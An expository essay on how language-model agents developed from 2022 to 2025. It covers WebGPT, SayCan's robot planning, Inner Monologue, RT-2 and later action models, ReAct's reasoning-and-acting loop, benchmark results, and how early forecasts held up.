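# What Was Expected of Language-Model Agents in 2022 and What Happened by 2025

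## The systems of 2022 and the kinds of prediction made from them

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes a task. The action may be a web search, a mouse click, a change to a program or a command to a robot. By the end of 2025, many programmers used such agents, and several companies sold them for general work on a computer. Their main ideas predate the chatbots that made language models famous. Between December 2021 and October 2022, five systems appeared that together covered web browsing, robots, games and ordinary software, and people began to publish predictions about what would follow.

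WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, answered questions by searching and reading the web through a text-only browser. In April 2022 Google researchers presented SayCan, in which a language model proposed a robot's next step and a second model rated whether the robot could carry it out. Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022, was a single network that chatted, captioned images, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On 14 September 2022 the start-up Adept showed ACT-1, a model that operated software through a web browser. In October 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning between actions. All five came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

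### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text. The network guesses each next token (a word or piece of a word), and a training program adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, to make the right token more likely. The trained model writes by predicting a token, appending it, and predicting again. A model with only this training can produce a passable essay, but it has not learned the commands of any particular piece of software. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave this as their reason for collecting data from people. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they started from, could not have learned what a valid command in their browser looked like.

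The cheapest remedy is prompting, which means steering a model with instructions and a few worked examples. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote out six solved questions by hand, put them before a new question, and let the model continue in the same way. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so there is no training run to pay for, but the instructions and examples must fit into the model's input.

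Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 cases of people answering questions with a text browser and trained GPT-3 to issue the same commands.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. To provide the reward for WebGPT, people compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and marked which one they preferred, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those preferences. They then let the browsing model attempt questions and adjusted its weights towards the attempts that scored well. The gain was modest, with judges preferring the resulting answers to those of the fine-tuned model 58% of the time. A simpler use of the reward model did better. The fine-tuned model wrote 64 answers, the system kept the one with the highest score, and judges preferred that answer 68% of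 the time. The best version of WebGPT used this selection method without reinforcement learning. In 2022, this result did not make reinforcement learning look like the obvious way for agents to learn.

However they are trained, these systems run in much the same way. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it a description of the situation. The model writes an action, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next action. This cycle is called the agent loop. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order.

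One of the examples that Yao and colleagues wrote for their prompt is a short trajectory. The scaffold has three commands, which search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. The question concerns a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom the show's creator named him after. The trajectory opens with a thought, a line of plain text that changes nothing outside the model. The thought is that the song does not matter and that searching for Milhouse is enough. The search returns the opening of the article, which describes a recurring character and names the actor who voices him, but gives no namesake. The next thought is that the namesake is missing and that the next step could be to look up "named after". The lookup finds a sentence about President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous, and the third action finishes with Nixon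 as the answer. The model read this example and then had to produce its own thoughts and commands for new questions.

Other systems ran the loop differently. WebGPT began every step with a fresh input containing a written summary of the run so far, so the model could no longer see anything the summary left out. Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), needed no words for most of its tasks. It converted screen images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints into tokens alongside ordinary text, so the next token it predicted could move a robot's arm. The network was small, with 1.2 billion weights against 175 billion for the largest WebGPT, and its input held 1,024 tokens. It trained on 604 tasks and reached more than half of the expert score on over 450 of them.

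### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent that runs in a loop for many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the task needs all *n* steps to succeed, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

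The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can take with success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, that is 13 steps at a step accuracy of 95%, about 69 at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%. When step accuracy is already high, small improvements greatly increase the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests understate the value of a better model. The formula therefore doesn't particularly support pessimism, because long tasks that look hopeless at one level of accuracy look within reach at a slightly higher one.

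These calculations assume that errors occur independently, at the same rate on every step, and that the agent can never repair one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states these assumptions, but its experiments find that models do not keep a constant accuracy and may correct their mistakes. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but repairs four in five of those errors before they do damage, its effective failure rate is 1% per step, and it completes twenty steps successfully 82% of the time instead of 36%. For an error rate *e* and a repair rate *r*, the success rate over *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. This slightly overstates the agent's success, since a repair takes extra steps that can themselves go wrong.

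Another of the hand-written examples by Yao and colleagues contains such a repair. A search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page, the scaffold returns a list of similar titles, and the next action searches for the film of that name, so the mistake wastes only one step. In other tasks, a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 trajectories, found that success fell with length wherever the task was not trivial for the model. It fell fastest on a family of cipher tasks, in which one misapplied edit spoils every later step however well the model reasons afterwards.

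Real agents repair some of their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared failed runs of an older GPT-4 model with runs of a later one and found that the newer model adapted to mistakes where the older one repeated actions that had already failed. The comparison covered about 60 transcripts and gave no repair rate. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a second model acting as judge found that an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. In the formula above, a 19% repair rate raises the chance of completing twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, from 36% to about 44%, so the agent would still fail more than half the time. The 19% figure describes a weak model and depends on the judge's reading, so it can't be assumed to hold for the strongest systems.

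More accurate models do not always correct a larger share of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7%. This may be because the few errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones. The system around a model can also correct errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) proposes breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces, having a model handle one at a time, and correcting errors along the way.

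Researchers dispute which model of failure fits agents best. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that a constant chance of failure per human-minute explains METR's data reasonably well. If the chance is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents of the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. A constant chance of failure also implies that a model reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), a difference Ord considered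 within the noise.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis on 4 February 2026. A new fit to the same kind of data, with a second parameter that lets the failure rate change during a task, had shown the rate falling for every AI model. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that agents do better on very long tasks than his earlier model implied, though their failure rate falls less steeply than humans' does.

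Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task. If half the tasks have a 99% success rate per step and half have 90%, the average success rate at ten steps is 63%. A single constant failure rate would then predict 39% at twenty steps, but the true average is 47% because the easier tasks still usually succeed. The curve looks like that of an agent that fails less as it goes on, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish a falling failure rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Under assumptions that METR's data cannot verify, Zhao's reanalysis gives evidence against a falling rate for five frontier models in an older METR release, while in the newer release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.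 Success does drop with length, partly because errors compound, but nobody has settled how the risk changes during a task.

### Four kinds of prediction and how to judge them

What people said in 2022 about the future of these systems falls into four kinds, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

Some predictions were about whether a general model with a good prompt would be enough or each job would need its own training, and whether the model would act through text commands, a robot's skills or a screen. These can be checked against how the agents in use in 2025 were built, though a vague prediction would fit almost any design.

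Predictions about what would hold agents back are harder to score. Unrepaired errors compound as a matter of arithmetic, but the forecast that agents would therefore fail at tasks of an hour or a day depends on how accurate each step becomes and how many errors the agent repairs. An obstacle may also have been real in 2022 and gone by 2025, in which case the author described it correctly but misjudged how long it would last.

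A prediction about how fast something will happen needs a date or a rate, because "soon" is too vague to be right or wrong. Unlike the other kinds of prediction, a warning about what could go wrong is confirmed by one clear case, but a few years without one do little to refute it. If a particular accident has not happened in three years, the danger may have been imaginary, or few people may yet have given agents the access that would make it possible.

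Hindsight can make all four look more accurate than they were, especially where the wording was loose, so a fair verdict starts from the original words rather than a later paraphrase. It also needs a test of what a reader in 2022 would have accepted as the statement coming true, and a cutoff date. The cutoff here is the end of 2025, with later work mentioned where it changes the answer. Ord's half-life hypothesis shows why the date matters. It was still his published hypothesis on 31 December 2025, but five weeks later he had given it up, and by the end of 2026 Zhao was disputing the evidence that had persuaded him to do so.

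The last distinction is between a forecast and a hope, and a single page often contains both. "A Generalist Agent", DeepMind's paper on Gato, explains that the network was kept small so that it could control a robot in real time, and says that better hardware and designs "will naturally increase the feasible model size". That is a forecast, and a much larger network controlling a robot in real time would support it. A few lines earlier, the paper hypothesises that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters", on the way to covering any task or body of interest. This is a hope, with no date or threshold, so no result by the end of 2025 could have shown it to be wrong. It would be unfair to count it as a failed or successful prediction, but it does show what DeepMind's researchers were aiming for.

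## SayCan and language models that plan for robots

In 2022, language models could give household advice that robots could not follow. When Google researchers told OpenAI's GPT-3 about a spilled drink and asked for help, it suggested a vacuum cleaner, and Google's FLAN apologised for the spill (Ichter and Hausman, 2022, *Towards Helpful Robots*). Neither answer helps a robot that has no vacuum cleaner and needs to know where to move its arm.

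SayCan was Google's attempt to get usable plans out of such models. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) had the model choose only from a fixed list of the robot's skills. Each skill was a short behaviour, such as picking up a can or driving to the table, with a label in plain English. The robot came from Everyday Robots, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, and had a wheeled base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. The planner was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, which the researchers steered by prompting alone.

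### How SayCan chooses a step

A language model can rate a phrase as well as write one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a phrase's tokens gives the probability of the whole phrase. SayCan's prompt presents the user's request as a dialogue in which the robot's reply begins "I would: 1.", and PaLM rates how likely each label in a list of skills is to come next. PaLM therefore can't propose using a vacuum cleaner unless that skill is on the list.

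The prompt contains 17 solved requests as examples for PaLM to follow. The researchers tested their effect on 50 instructions in a text-only simulation. PaLM produced a correct and properly ended plan 10% of the time with no examples, 64% with one, and 88% with all 17. Many of the failures without examples came from not ending the plan with "done". When the researchers dropped that requirement, PaLM planned about half the instructions correctly with no examples.

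PaLM received only text, so its scores took no account of what was in front of the robot. For that, SayCan uses a value function, a separate network that takes the camera image and a skill label and estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from there. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure. Under that reward scheme the expected reward is the probability of success. They call this estimate an affordance. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

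P(skill advances the request) ∝ P(skill succeeds from here) × P(label is the right next step)

The formula assumes that a skill makes progress only if it succeeds, and then with the probability given by the language score.

The table below is a worked example of one choice, with invented numbers. Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is at a table with a soda can on it and the sponge is on a counter across the room.

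| Skill | Language score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| pick up the coke can | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.043 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

With the language score alone, the robot would try to grasp a sponge that was not there. The product of the two scores is highest for "find a sponge", so the robot drives to the counter and the scaffold adds that step to the reply. On the next pass the sponge is in view, and "pick up the sponge" might have the highest product, at 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The cycle repeats until "done" has the highest product. In a real kitchen, the robot responded to a request like this by finding a sponge, picking it up, bringing it to the person and stopping.

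SayCan's feasibility scoring was simpler than the general method suggests. Of the skills in the main test, only picking up used a learned value function, and the researchers had to rescale its output before it behaved like a probability. For driving, they used the distance to the target, since the system already knew where the objects were. Putting something down always scored 1, and "done" had a fixed score of 0.1 so that the robot would stop when nothing else was possible.

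### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, ranging from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took ten or more steps, in the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether each plan would satisfy the request, and three people watched each run and judged whether the robot had done the job. A plan or run counted as a success if at least two of the three judged it successful.

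| Condition | Planned correctly | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| FLAN in place of PaLM | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM without affordance scores | 67% | not tested |
| Drawer tasks, 21 attempts | 100% | 33% |

The affordance scores helped most where the right step depended on the robot's situation. One group of 11 instructions included requests such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. PaLM planned 18% of these correctly on its own and 64% with the affordance scores. The robot also needed the language model as a planner, and it completed none of the 101 instructions when the researchers fed each one directly to the control network.

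SayCan did worst on long requests, planning 73% of them correctly and carrying out 47%. The most common planning failure on these requests was stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. SayCan also struggled with negation ("a snack that isn't an apple"). Ahn and colleagues avoided some of these failures by having PaLM write a short explanation before it rated the skills. For example, when asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the robot planned to fetch a lime soda. The paper reports a few successes with this method but no success rate.

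SayCan's planning success rate was three percentage points lower in the real kitchen than in the mock kitchen, and its execution success rate was fourteen points lower. The drop in execution was largest on 15 plainly worded instructions of the form "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". The planner got 93% of them right in both kitchens, but the robot carried out 87% in the mock kitchen and 47% in the real one.

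### What the researchers expected

Google's researchers expected better language models to make better robots. Ichter and Hausman, both members of the SayCan team, wrote that robotics might "ride the wave of progress" in language models. Vanhoucke (2022), then head of robotics at Google Research, went further in *Making robots more helpful with language*, writing that improving the language model was enough by itself to improve a robot's performance. The evidence was that PaLM scored 14 points higher than FLAN on planning and 13 points higher on execution. Vanhoucke singled out a 26-point gain in planning long tasks, but that group had only 15 instructions, of which PaLM planned 11 correctly and FLAN 7.

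A second comparison gave the idea less support. Ahn and colleagues tested PaLM in three sizes, without affordance scores. The smallest, with 8 billion weights, planned 38% of the instructions correctly, and the middle one, with 62 billion, planned 72%. The full model was almost nine times larger than the middle one but reached only 74%. Ahn and colleagues suspected that harder problems would show a bigger difference, which was reasonable.

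The SayCan researchers also expected the system's primary bottleneck to be the "range and capabilities of the underlying skills." They were cautious about the timescale. In August 2022, Silicon Republic quoted Karol Hausman as saying, "We are still far from this becoming a household staple."

The SayCan paper attributed 65% of errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores, but this count appears to cover only faulty plans in the mock kitchen, so it need not contradict the claim about skills. In that kitchen, planning went wrong in 16 of every 100 instructions, and in another 10 the robot failed to carry out a valid plan. If every successful run followed a valid plan, the language model caused about 10 of these 26 failures, the affordance scores about 6 and the execution of the skills 10. In the real kitchen, execution caused more failures than planning, with 21 per 100 instructions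 compared with 19.

Even these figures overstate how reliable the robot's skills were. The researchers had defined 551 skills, but for the main test they kept those that already worked well and suited long plans. They left out opening drawers because the robot did it too inconsistently. When they added drawers in a separate experiment, the planner got every task right, but the robot completed only a third of them. Most failures happened because it did not open the drawer wide enough or failed to close it, so even a perfect language model could not have improved the result. The 65% figure therefore describes only errors among skills picked for reliability, and the researchers were right that the skills limited what the robot could do.

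Teaching the robots skills also took a lot of data. Over eleven months, operators used virtual-reality controllers on ten robots to record 68,000 demonstrations for imitation. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, and the researchers could add about 12,000 successful ones to the training data. SayCan could use a better language model without any new robot data, but learning a new skill required a lot of it.

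### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, responded to Google's announcement in August 2022 with an essay on his newsletter. He found the demonstration impressive but the idea worrying, because language models misunderstand people in unpredictable ways, and a misunderstanding that is embarrassing on a screen could break things or hurt someone when a robot acts on it. He credited Google with checking whether a requested action was feasible, but argued that feasible actions can still be harmful. In his example, a user asks the robot to put the cat in the dishwasher, or says "put it in the dishwasher" and the model takes "it" to mean the cat.

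The affordance score does not address this, since it estimates only whether a skill will work. A robot that is good at loading a dishwasher might give a high score to putting the cat in it. The formula also has no term for damage. It treats a failed skill as no progress, so an attempt that smashes a glass counts the same as one that leaves it on the counter.

Google's better answer was the fixed list. Ichter and Hausman pointed out that rating options limits the model to preselected responses, and Vanhoucke wrote that the system could only use commands that were safe for a robot to perform. He also listed ordinary protections such as force limits and emergency stops. In the test kitchen, the fixed list does rule out putting the cat in the dishwasher, because the robot had no skill for putting anything there.

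Limiting the robot to a list of approved skills doesn't prevent misunderstandings. One of the 101 test instructions was "I left something on the table, can you throw it away?" A robot that chose the wrong object could throw out somebody's unopened drink using only approved skills. The list also protects people only while it is short, and Ahn and colleagues wanted to make it longer. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general trade-off. Systems that translate speech into a fixed set of formal symbols are easier to inspect and can support formal guarantees of safety, but they limit what a person can ask for. Systems that go directly from language to movement are more flexible, but their behaviour is harder to explain or guarantee.

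Marcus also questioned the robot's reliability. It succeeded around 75% of the time at best, with six verbs to choose from, and he asked readers to imagine a machine that lifted a grandfather into bed successfully three times out of four. He compared the demonstration with those of driverless cars, which had looked good for years while rare situations kept the cars off most roads. He thought more data would probably not fix this, because a home robot can't make millions of mistakes in order to learn. He wrote that nobody should expect reliable robots of this kind "in the next several years".

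### Letting the planner know what happened

SayCan's makers acknowledged another weakness. After a skill ran, the scaffold added it to the plan as though it had worked. If a can slipped from the gripper, the affordance scores on the next pass might reflect the new scene, but PaLM's prompt still recorded a successful pick. This affects long tasks most, because uncorrected errors compound.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, July 2022) gave the language model feedback after each action. Other components of the system added a line of text to the model's prompt, recording whether the action had succeeded and which objects were visible. The model, PaLM, needed no further training. To test whether the robot could recover from failures, the researchers ran kitchen tasks both normally and with a person deliberately making its skills fail.

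| Kitchen tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Picking and placing, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving about and fetching, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| All 120 evaluations | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan's 30.8% is far below its earlier 74%, largely because of the deliberate disturbances. The gain from feedback is still large, and some of it appears in the undisturbed runs. However, a person, rather than a vision model, told the planner which objects were in the kitchen. On a tabletop robot, where an object-recognition model and simple rules provided the feedback, success rose from 20% to 90%, with ten runs per task.

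Feedback also led the model to do things that the prompt had not demonstrated. The researchers made a purple block too heavy for the robot to lift. When the robot failed to lift it and a line reporting this was added to the prompt, the model proposed finding a lighter block. In some runs, however, the model ignored the feedback and chose skills for objects that were not there.

Huang and colleagues agreed with the SayCan team that the main limit was the robot's low-level skills, which can hold back even a language model that reasons well. The disturbed picking tasks show this, since two in three went unfinished even with the fullest feedback.

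### From a list of skills to trained action models

Google's robotics group then concentrated on the skills. In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Byrne and Tan (2023) described the plan as making the learning of physical skills a problem of scale, as with language. Their example was RT-1, a network trained on 130,000 recorded episodes from 13 robots, covering more than 700 tasks. Adding more data and more varied data helped it handle new objects and rooms, but they noted that robot data, unlike text, is extremely scarce. They expected helpful everyday robots "within our lifetimes", a forecast too vague to check in 2025.

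By July 2023 the researchers had begun to doubt SayCan's division of labour. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) argued in *RT-2* that a language model used only as a planner gives instructions to controllers that have learned nothing from the web. The controller moving the arm therefore lacks knowledge the planner may have, such as what a hammer is for. The researchers instead trained one model to do both jobs. They started from models that answer questions about images and trained them further on robot recordings, with each movement written as text. Eight whole numbers described a movement: three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper, and one that signalled the end of the task. Apart from the end signal, each number took one of 256 values. The model could then answer "what action should the robot take?" by predicting tokens, as it did for any other question.

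Gato had already put words and joint movements into one stream of tokens, but DeepMind had trained it from scratch and kept it small. RT-2 started from models already trained on web data, and its largest version had 55 billion weights. That was too big to run on a robot, so the robot sent its camera images over a network to a cluster of processors and received one to three commands a second.

Over about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 could apply knowledge from the web to robot tasks. It could place an object by a given number or icon, although no robot recording contained such an instruction. When prompted to reason first, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer. But its physical movements came only from the robot recordings. Web data let RT-2 use those movements in new ways but could not teach it new ones, such as folding cloth.

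Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 (here called action models) accept freely worded instructions, so they do away with SayCan's fixed list and the protection it gave.

### Planners and action models in 2025

SayCan's division between planner and controller survived this change. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a planning model that directs a separate action model. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the weather forecast, decide to include a rain jacket, and instruct the action model to pack it. The planner also watches the result and decides when each step is finished, which Inner Monologue had used separate components to do.

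The team tested how much the planner mattered by changing it while keeping the action model the same. One version used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. The other used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Gemini model with further training in spatial reasoning, planning and judging progress. The eight tasks included a nine-step job and sorting rubbish with the help of a web search.

| Cause of failure | General-purpose planner | Planner trained for physical tasks |
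|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

This is good evidence for the 2022 expectation that better language models would make better robots. Replacing the planner halved the failures with no change to the model that moved the arms. Failures of the action model fell too, perhaps because it received clearer instructions. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more capable than PaLM in general but still failed often as a planner. The gain came from training aimed at physical tasks, so robots did not simply "ride the wave", as Ichter and Hausman had hoped. In a related test, longer written reasoning improved the specialised model's answers about physical scenes much more than it improved Flash's.

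The action model also writes out its reasoning, but without a planner it averaged at most 44% on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. The combined system often came close to 80%. DeepMind points out that the action model is smaller and built mainly for movement, so the comparison doesn't show that a planner must be separate. All of these figures come from DeepMind's own tests.

In the table, the system with the better planner failed 9% of the time because of wrong plans and another 9% because of failed actions. Even a planner that made no mistakes, in its instructions or in judging when a step was finished, would therefore have left the system failing 9% of the time. This fits the SayCan team's view that skills would be a lasting limit, but it does not show that they were the primary limit in 2025. The way robots acquired skills had also changed considerably. DeepMind trained one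 action model on data from three kinds of robot, including a humanoid, and found that a robot could sometimes perform a task that only another kind had practised. The humanoid, which had the least data of its own, gained the most from the others' data. Sharing data eased the shortage that Byrne and Tan had described, although every physical skill still had to be learned from recordings of some robot.

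The company Physical Intelligence chose to keep planning and movement in one model. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, included several members of the SayCan team, Hausman and Ichter among them. Their model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements for that subtask:

P(movement, subtask | scene, request) = P(movement | scene, subtask) × P(subtask | scene, request)

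The last factor corresponds to SayCan's language score, except that the model now has the camera images when it chooses. It has no separate estimate of whether a skill would succeed, as SayCan did, and instead learns what is feasible from its training examples.

In the first phase of training, 97.6% of those examples came from sources such as other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned images from the web. The rest came from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in real homes. The researchers reported that the resulting robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes from a general request. SayCan had operated in one office kitchen and a replica of it, with objects whose locations it already knew.

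Marcus had argued that home robots could never collect data on the scale that language models use, and would have to learn from small amounts. He was right about the home data, and the RT-2 paper made much the same point. π0.5 got around the problem by taking most of its data from other sources, which his argument did not consider. His broader claim, that building a robot on a language model with so little understanding of the world "can't be a recipe for success", has held up poorly. The later systems were all built on such models, and they did more than SayCan could.

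DeepMind's team addressed his question about harm more directly than the affordance score had, by releasing a new version of ASIMOV, a test of whether a model recognises physical danger that draws partly on real injury reports. In one case, based on a report of a three-year-old with a pill from a grandmother's pill case, the model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and decide whether a proposed action would reduce the risk. SayCan had no means of making these judgements. The team reported that its new planner was better than the previous one at recognising risks and knowing when to intervene. But a better score on test questions does not show how often the robot would miss a danger in a home. The objection stands as a warning, and no result here shows that the risk is small enough for a robot that accepts any instruction.

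Hausman's caution and Marcus's forecast agreed on timing, and both still held at the end of 2025. Black and colleagues presented their work in unfamiliar homes as a proof of concept. They claimed to be the first to show a robot with a fully learned controller doing long, dexterous jobs in entirely new homes, which is still far from a machine that a family could rely on every day. Marcus's forecast had been right for three years, but it remained open because he gave no end date for his "next several years".

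## ReAct and the loop of reasoning and acting

SayCan's planner rated the possible next steps and picked one, usually without writing down why. Inner Monologue added reports of what had just happened, but the planner could still do little reasoning in words. ReAct, which appeared in October 2022 and takes its name from "reasoning" and "acting", let the model reason in free text between actions.

Before ReAct, language models could already reason and act, but separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps before each answer, and the model writes similar steps for a new question. This helps with arithmetic and common-sense problems, but every fact comes from the model's own weights, and an early false one can cause errors in later steps. WebGPT could fetch web pages and SayCan could move a robot, but neither was designed to reason about its goal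 or keep notes on its progress. Yao and colleagues expected each ability to make up for what the other lacked, with searches supplying facts for the reasoning and the reasoning guiding the next search.

### Thoughts as a kind of action

At step *t* of a run, the agent's context is its trajectory so far:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. The agent chooses its next action from a set *A*, such as the three Wikipedia commands. ReAct enlarges the set:

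*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

A thought is a choice from *L*, the set of all possible pieces of text. It gives the scaffold no command to run and no result to add, so the context grows only by that thought and the model chooses again.

A thought can affect the run only because the model reads it at later steps. In one household game, an agent without thoughts went to a sink that held no pepper shaker and kept issuing commands as if one were there. Its context already listed the objects at the sink, and the pepper shaker was not among them. A thought such as "there is no pepper shaker here" would have stated that conclusion explicitly, so the model could use it when choosing the next action.

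*L* is hard to search because there is no limit to the sentences an agent could write. A system that learned by trial, with no prior knowledge of language, would almost never find a helpful one. Yao and colleagues therefore started with PaLM, the model SayCan used for planning, which could already write sensible sentences. They prompted it with examples in which a person had solved a task and typed their thoughts alongside the actions.

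For Wikipedia questions, the examples had a thought before every action. Household games could take more than fifty actions, so those examples had only a few thoughts, and the model decided when to write one.

### A Wikipedia question, step by step

The first example in the Wikipedia prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. A search returns only an article's first five sentences, or five similar titles if no article matches, and a lookup returns one matching sentence at a time. Search engines of the time were much better, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to have to find the right page by reasoning.

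| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then where its eastern sector extends, then that area's elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building in Colorado and nearby |
| The text does not mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| The High Plains' elevation is needed | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to one of two regions |
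| The one in the United States is needed | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That is the answer | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The researchers wrote this run themselves as an example for PaLM to copy. They made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of each example. Removing the thoughts left a prompt for acting alone, and removing the actions and results left one for reasoning alone. In the reasoning-only version, the example simply states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and that these rise to 7,000 feet. A model that copies this version has to produce such facts from memory, even when it doesn't know them.

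### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested the Wikipedia agent on two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts only if it matches the answer key exactly. In Fever, the agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to do either.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
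| Answering at once | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote of 21 reasoned answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

ReAct scored higher than acting alone on both benchmarks. It also clearly beat reasoning alone on Fever, where a true and a false claim may differ in one small detail, so checking the source helps. On HotpotQA, it scored two points below reasoning alone and slightly below answering directly without reasoning or searching.

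The best results from prompting came from combining ReAct with reasoning from memory. In one combination, the system used ReAct first. If ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever, the system took a majority vote among several answers the model had reasoned out from memory. In the other, the system voted first and used ReAct only if no answer won at least half the votes, on the theory that a split vote meant the model did not know the answer. With three to five votes, these combinations did as well as voting alone did with 21. Even so, the best systems trained for each task were much more accurate, nearly twice as accurate on HotpotQA. They had learned from roughly 90,000 to 140,000 examples, while ReAct's prompt contained three or six.

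### How the Wikipedia agent failed

To find out why the methods failed on HotpotQA, the researchers read through samples of runs and sorted the wrong answers by cause.

| Cause of a wrong answer | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Searches that found nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
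| Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

The paper reports sampling 50 wrong answers per method. Each would then count for 2%, which cannot produce shares of 47%, 23% and 29%, so the actual sample size is unclear. The overall pattern is strong enough to hold despite this. Looking things up eliminated made-up facts as a cause of failure but introduced new kinds of error.

The last row suggests that the benchmark understated the accuracy of both methods. If nearly three in ten wrong answers were right in substance, counting them as correct would raise ReAct and reasoning alone from under 30% to almost 50%, and leave the two nearly level. Some of the benchmark's answers were also out of date. One question asked for the size of a hotel that had grown since the benchmark was created, and of the four basic methods only ReAct found the current figure.

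ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and command, a fault Auto-GPT shared in 2023. Allowing more steps did not help, since fewer than 1% of ReAct's correct HotpotQA answers took all seven steps, and a run that had not finished by then usually failed.

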